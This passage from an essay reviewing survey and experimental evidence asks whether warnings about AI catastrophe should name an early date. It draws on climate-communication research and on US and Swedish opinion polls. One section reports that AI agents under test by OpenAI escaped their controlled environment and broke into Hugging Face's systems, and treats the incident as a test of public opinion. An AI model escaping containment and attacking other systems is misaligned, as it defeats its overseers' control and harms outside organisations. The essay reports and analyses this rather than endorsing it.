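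This removes one objection to talking about catastrophe, but it doesn't settle whether to call catastrophe imminent, because the warnings concerned long-term risks. A claim that disaster is two years away might compete more directly with present harms for people's attention, or it might make people take both more seriously.

Some campaigners have drawn a different lesson from the priority the public gives to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns should focus on everyday concerns. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Forcing a choice avoids the problem that some people rate everything highly. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages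 about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. But the themes differ in much more than distance. A parent may choose a message about children because she cares most about her children, and a sceptic may reject one about extinction because he thinks it will never happen. The wording of individual messages also mattered. A single message about an AI therapist pulled the average for mental health from zero to well below zero. Each theme had only three messages, so its average is weak evidence of how people respond to the whole subject.

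The rankings also show only which messages people find more compelling than others, not whether any of them changes minds. In their job-loss experiment, Menon and Zhang gave the top-ranked theme a near date and still found no change in policy preferences. Trippenbach's focus groups suggest one reason. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way could believe that AI will replace her by 2030 and decide to retrain without changing her views on policy.

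There is little evidence about how AI experts judge forecasts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so distance was a common reason for not worrying even among people who work on AI.

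Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings and asked for their views before and after. The first, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a vivid scenario set in the near future. The second, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explained why AI might not do what people want. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general. The fourth, included for comparison, was an ordinary magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the readings had similar effects.

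Field interprets this as a sign of firmly held worldviews. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Their comments are more informative. One objected to extending a trend in computing power until it reaches human intelligence, and another argued that past trends cannot predict the future at all. These readers treated an early date as a claim to dispute, as the credibility explanation would predict.

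A longer and more personal format seemed to have more effect in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a talk at Harvard that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The talk and discussion lasted about an hour, and 89 people answered the same questions before and after.

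The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and a few of them crossing the 60% line could move the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

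Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the room. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The audience was unusual, since 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The event was an argument that the danger is real, and the survey included no question about when people expected it.

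As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have given people different dates for an AI catastrophe and compared their responses. Such an experiment would need to vary the date separately from the reasons for believing it, and to check that the manipulation worked by asking readers when they expect the catastrophe.

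## How far the climate findings apply to warnings about AI

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone deciding whether to call an AI catastrophe imminent has to reason from the climate research. The three assumptions behind the advice to make climate change feel close all proved doubtful, but each could turn out differently for AI.

### Whether people see advanced AI as remote

Two surveys that asked the public when advances in AI would happen got nearly opposite answers. The first was the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, run by the Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI systems. Its median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), which lists no funder, reports a 2024 survey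 that asked 1,026 Swedes about six possible developments. Most thought the more dramatic ones would never happen.

| Swedish respondents who expect | Within 10 years | In 11 to 20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| A very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| AI that does all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
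| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

The wording probably explains much of the disagreement. AIMS did not define its terms, so a respondent impressed by ChatGPT could reasonably answer that "general" AI was a year or two away. The Swedish question asked about computers and robots doing every type of job, which is far more demanding. Experts' answers also depend on wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116.

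The Swedish survey is more useful to a communicator because it separates whether people expect something to happen from when they expect it. Among the third who expect uncontrollable superintelligence, about half expect it within 15 years. For the other two-thirds, the event is distant in likelihood, and an earlier date won't make it feel closer to someone who thinks it will never happen. Most of those who expect AI to cause a very large rise in unemployment expect it within ten years, so giving them an early date adds little to what they already believe.

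Americans are less dismissive. In a survey of 1,099 US citizens published in April by the polling company YouGov (2026), 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. But the same people expected little to change in ten years. 26% rated AI as better than professionals at scientific research now, and 28% thought it would be better a decade from now. For creating software the figures were 34% and 37%, and for running a business 12% and 14%. Either most people expect slow progress, or many of them were expressing how much they like the idea of AI doing these jobs. In both cases, it seems people can believe AI will eventually surpass us without expecting much soon.

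AI also resembles climate change in that people expect others to bear more of the effects. In the YouGov survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. In March 2026, 70% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. According to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it could make their own job obsolete. Many of the others may be right not to be concerned, since a technology can shrink the job market without threatening most current workers.

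Questions about extinction are harder to interpret. In YouGov's April survey, 45% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. People can be concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because they think it would be terrible even though it is very unlikely. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. Widespread concern about AI therefore doesn't show that people think an AI catastrophe is probable or near.

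### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A real event like this might make the danger feel closer than any leaflet could. If it did, polls taken before and after July should differ.

The poll results do differ, but the attack may not be the reason. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large, the difference would have to be almost 4 points to rule out chance. The August poll was also taken after the attack, so later news could explain the rise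 at least as well. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and several company heads called for slower development.

Opinion of AI was also becoming more negative before July. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents in the March Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a larger share than a year earlier. A reader who saw only the September figures could easily think the attack caused a rise that had been under way for a year.

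The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of concern about extinction covers three years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Much else happened in AI over that period. Results from different pollsters are also hard to compare. In a May and June poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, and in an October poll 33% of adults saw a "high risk" of it, but the questions and populations differed. Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare.

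The most direct evidence about the attack comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. In late July, the message supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants who would earlier have dismissed the danger as conjecture found it plausible.

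Most of them had not heard of the attack before, so the news alone had not brought the danger closer to them, but hearing about it in a message apparently did. This is more encouraging than the climate record, though the evidence is much weaker than an experiment. Engagious does not give the number of participants or name a client, and there was no control group. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, in the second version it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising.

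If the story did work, it was probably by changing how likely the danger seemed. It described something that had already happened, which gave listeners a reason to think that AI systems can escape human control, but it gave no date for a catastrophe. This is consistent with the Australian climate videos of 2017, which raised concern mainly through certainty and social closeness. But a hacked company is a much smaller harm than human extinction, and many people judge the two risks differently. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

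### Whether closeness would produce support for a policy

Support for regulating AI was already high before the attack, so a warning has less room to increase it. In YouGov's April survey, 75% wanted more regulation. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

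The share of people who agree with a statement overstates support for it, because some people agree with whatever statement they are given. In AIMS, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed when asked about opposing it, which adds up to 108%. The AI Policy Institute avoided part of this problem by also making voters choose between two policies, and their answers depended heavily on the alternative offered.

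| Choice offered in June 2026 | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |

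Support for the data centre ban fell by 19 points, or a third, when safety rules were offered as an alternative, although the ban's wording stayed the same. An effect the size of the average for climate messages would raise support from 50% to only about 52%. Support for a ban therefore probably depends more on which alternative voters are offered than on how campaigners phrase the date.

Urgency also does not favour one policy over another. Someone who believes that transformative AI is two years away may want a pause, or may want the United States to develop it before China does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China, yet more wanted to slow development than to stop it. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did,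 though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Believing that transformative AI will arrive soon could strengthen any of these positions.

Engagious also found in its first round that participants supported all six policies it described, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that people can support these policies without feeling that catastrophe is close. But the public gives AI low priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in the magazine's May and June poll of 3,008 voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

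About 25% of voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not rank it as a top issue. Another 2% or so did both, which is roughly 7% of those who think extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 5% ranked AI as a top issue. Rounding makes both percentages rough, but voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely to treat AI as a political priority. Some of them may imagine extinction as far off, in which case a near date could greatly raise the priority they give AI, even if it didn't change their support for policies. Respondents were not asked when they expected extinction. Others may have given a casual answer to a question they had never considered.

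### The case for giving an early date

People who call the danger imminent generally say so because they believe it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote a post in September supporting a slowdown in the development of new models, after current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. If he is right, omitting the timeframe because it tests poorly would keep people from learning something they need to know.

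The date in a warning matters because preparation takes time. Suppose a country needs four years to pass a licensing law and hire inspectors. A legislator who expects dangerous systems in 20 years can wait 16 years before starting, while one who expects them in five years can wait only one. Both may support the law equally strongly on a five-point scale, which is what most experiments measure. An experiment that finds no difference in support could therefore miss a difference in how soon people think the law is needed, which is the main thing a date is supposed to change.

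Fors Connolly and colleagues argue that if experts see serious risks from systems that the public expects much later or never, governments may find it harder to regulate and may invest too little in long-term safety. The Sentience Institute argues that if people expect such systems within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation. Its survey does not show this, because it did not test whether people who expect these systems sooner are more supportive. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, earlier dates did not raise support.

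The argument from honesty is stronger than the argument from persuasion, but a speaker who relies on it must meet a higher standard. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening within a decade also believes there is a 90% chance that it won't. A campaign that turns this forecast into "we have ten years left" misrepresents it.

### The risks of a dated forecast

The experts' dates vary so widely that almost any campaign can find one to quote. The 2,778 researchers gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In December 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, estimated that artificial general intelligence would arrive in August 2032. By April 2025 their estimate was 2031. An audience that hears 2027 from one speaker and 2047 from another may conclude, mostly correctly, that nobody knows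 the date.

A warning that gives a date can also damage the speaker's credibility if the date passes without the event. The median AIMS respondent in 2023 expected artificial general intelligence by about 2025, and people still disagree about whether it has arrived. How much credibility a speaker should lose over a missed date depends on how she stated it. Suppose she says that a disaster will happen by 2027, and a listener thinks she is equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist. The listener thinks such a claim would come true 80% of the time from a well-informed speaker and 1% of the time from an alarmist. If 2027 passes without the disaster, the listener should lower the chance that she is well informed from 50% to about 17%.

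If she had instead said that there was a 10% chance of disaster by 2027, the date would usually pass without one whether she was well informed or alarmist. If the chance of disaster is 10% when the speaker is well informed and 1% when she is alarmist, the listener's trust should fall only from 50% to about 48%. These numbers are invented, and real audiences may not reason like this. Many will remember the date and forget the 10%, so a careful forecast could reduce trust in its author as much as a careless one.

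Who gives a warning may matter as much as the date in it. In the first round of the Engagious tests, the warnings that failed with conservatives came from executives of companies that build AI. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes, so some of his supporters will take any forecast of disaster as partisan.

A warning can also fail because people see nothing they can do. A person who worries about climate change can at least insulate her house or fly less. A person who worries about AI can do hardly anything comparable, since giving up a chatbot does not make the next model safer and most useful actions are political. Baobao Zhang, who ran the job-loss experiment with Menon, says in Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) that many people feel they "don't have much say and control over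 how AI is being used". Some liberals in the Engagious groups doubted that rules would help, because they expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly.

This is a reason to attach a specific demand, such as support for a bill before Congress, to any warning. The demand might not work, since teaching people which climate actions were effective did not strengthen their intentions in the 2025 American trial. Researchers could test this for AI by giving people a warning with an early or a late date, with or without a bill they can ask their representative to support.

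### Where the two cases differ

Scientists agree that climate change is already causing damage, so messages about its nearness can build on that agreement. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is disputed, which makes distance in likelihood more important than distance in time. Communicators also have to address two separate likelihoods, because people can believe that very capable AI is coming without believing that it will be dangerous. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the views of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts on 71 possible developments. The experts thought the developments more likely than the public did, but also less risky. This shows that persuading people that powerful AI is near won't necessarily persuade them that it is a threat. It doesn't show that expecting AI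 makes people calmer, because experts differ from the public in many other ways.

Party positions on AI are also less settled than those on climate change, though that may not last. CBS News found in September that views did not closely follow partisanship, and in a study by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Other recent polls show clear partisan gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports one of these, an Economist/YouGov poll on how serious the risks are. The Blaze's article covers a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico, which breaks down results by 2024 vote.

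| Poll | View | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Want a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Want to pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | See the risks as very serious | 53% | 29% |
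| ABC News, October 2026 | See a high risk of extinction | 40% | 24% |

"Left" and "right" mean liberals and conservatives in the two YouGov rows on the end of humanity, and Democrats and Republicans, or their 2024 voters, in the others. The rows measure different things, so the smaller gap in June does not prove that the parties have moved apart since. The two YouGov rows are comparable, and between them the gap went from 3 points in one direction to 17 in the other within three years. The US parties split similarly over the cause of global warming in the 2000s. If this trend in concern about AI continues, warnings will increasingly meet the resistance that some Republicans showed to stories about distant climate victims.

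Many people have not yet made up their minds about AI. In YouGov's April survey, 19% were unsure whether AI would ever become more intelligent than people, 18% were unsure how concerned to be about extinction, and 26% never used AI tools. The story-writing experiments had their largest effects on people who knew little about a topic, so a message about AI might change more minds than a similar message about climate change. That advantage may not last, since 69% of Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

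Some AI campaigns address ministers, legislators and their staff rather than the public. None of the experiments on near and distant messages studied these groups. Unlike ordinary readers, officials can ask an adviser to check a forecast and have the power to act on it. They also have to answer for money spent on a disaster that does not happen by the predicted date. A null result among students or online volunteers is therefore poor evidence of how officials would respond to a date in a ministerial briefing, where it might determine whether a safety institute gets its budget this year or in five years.
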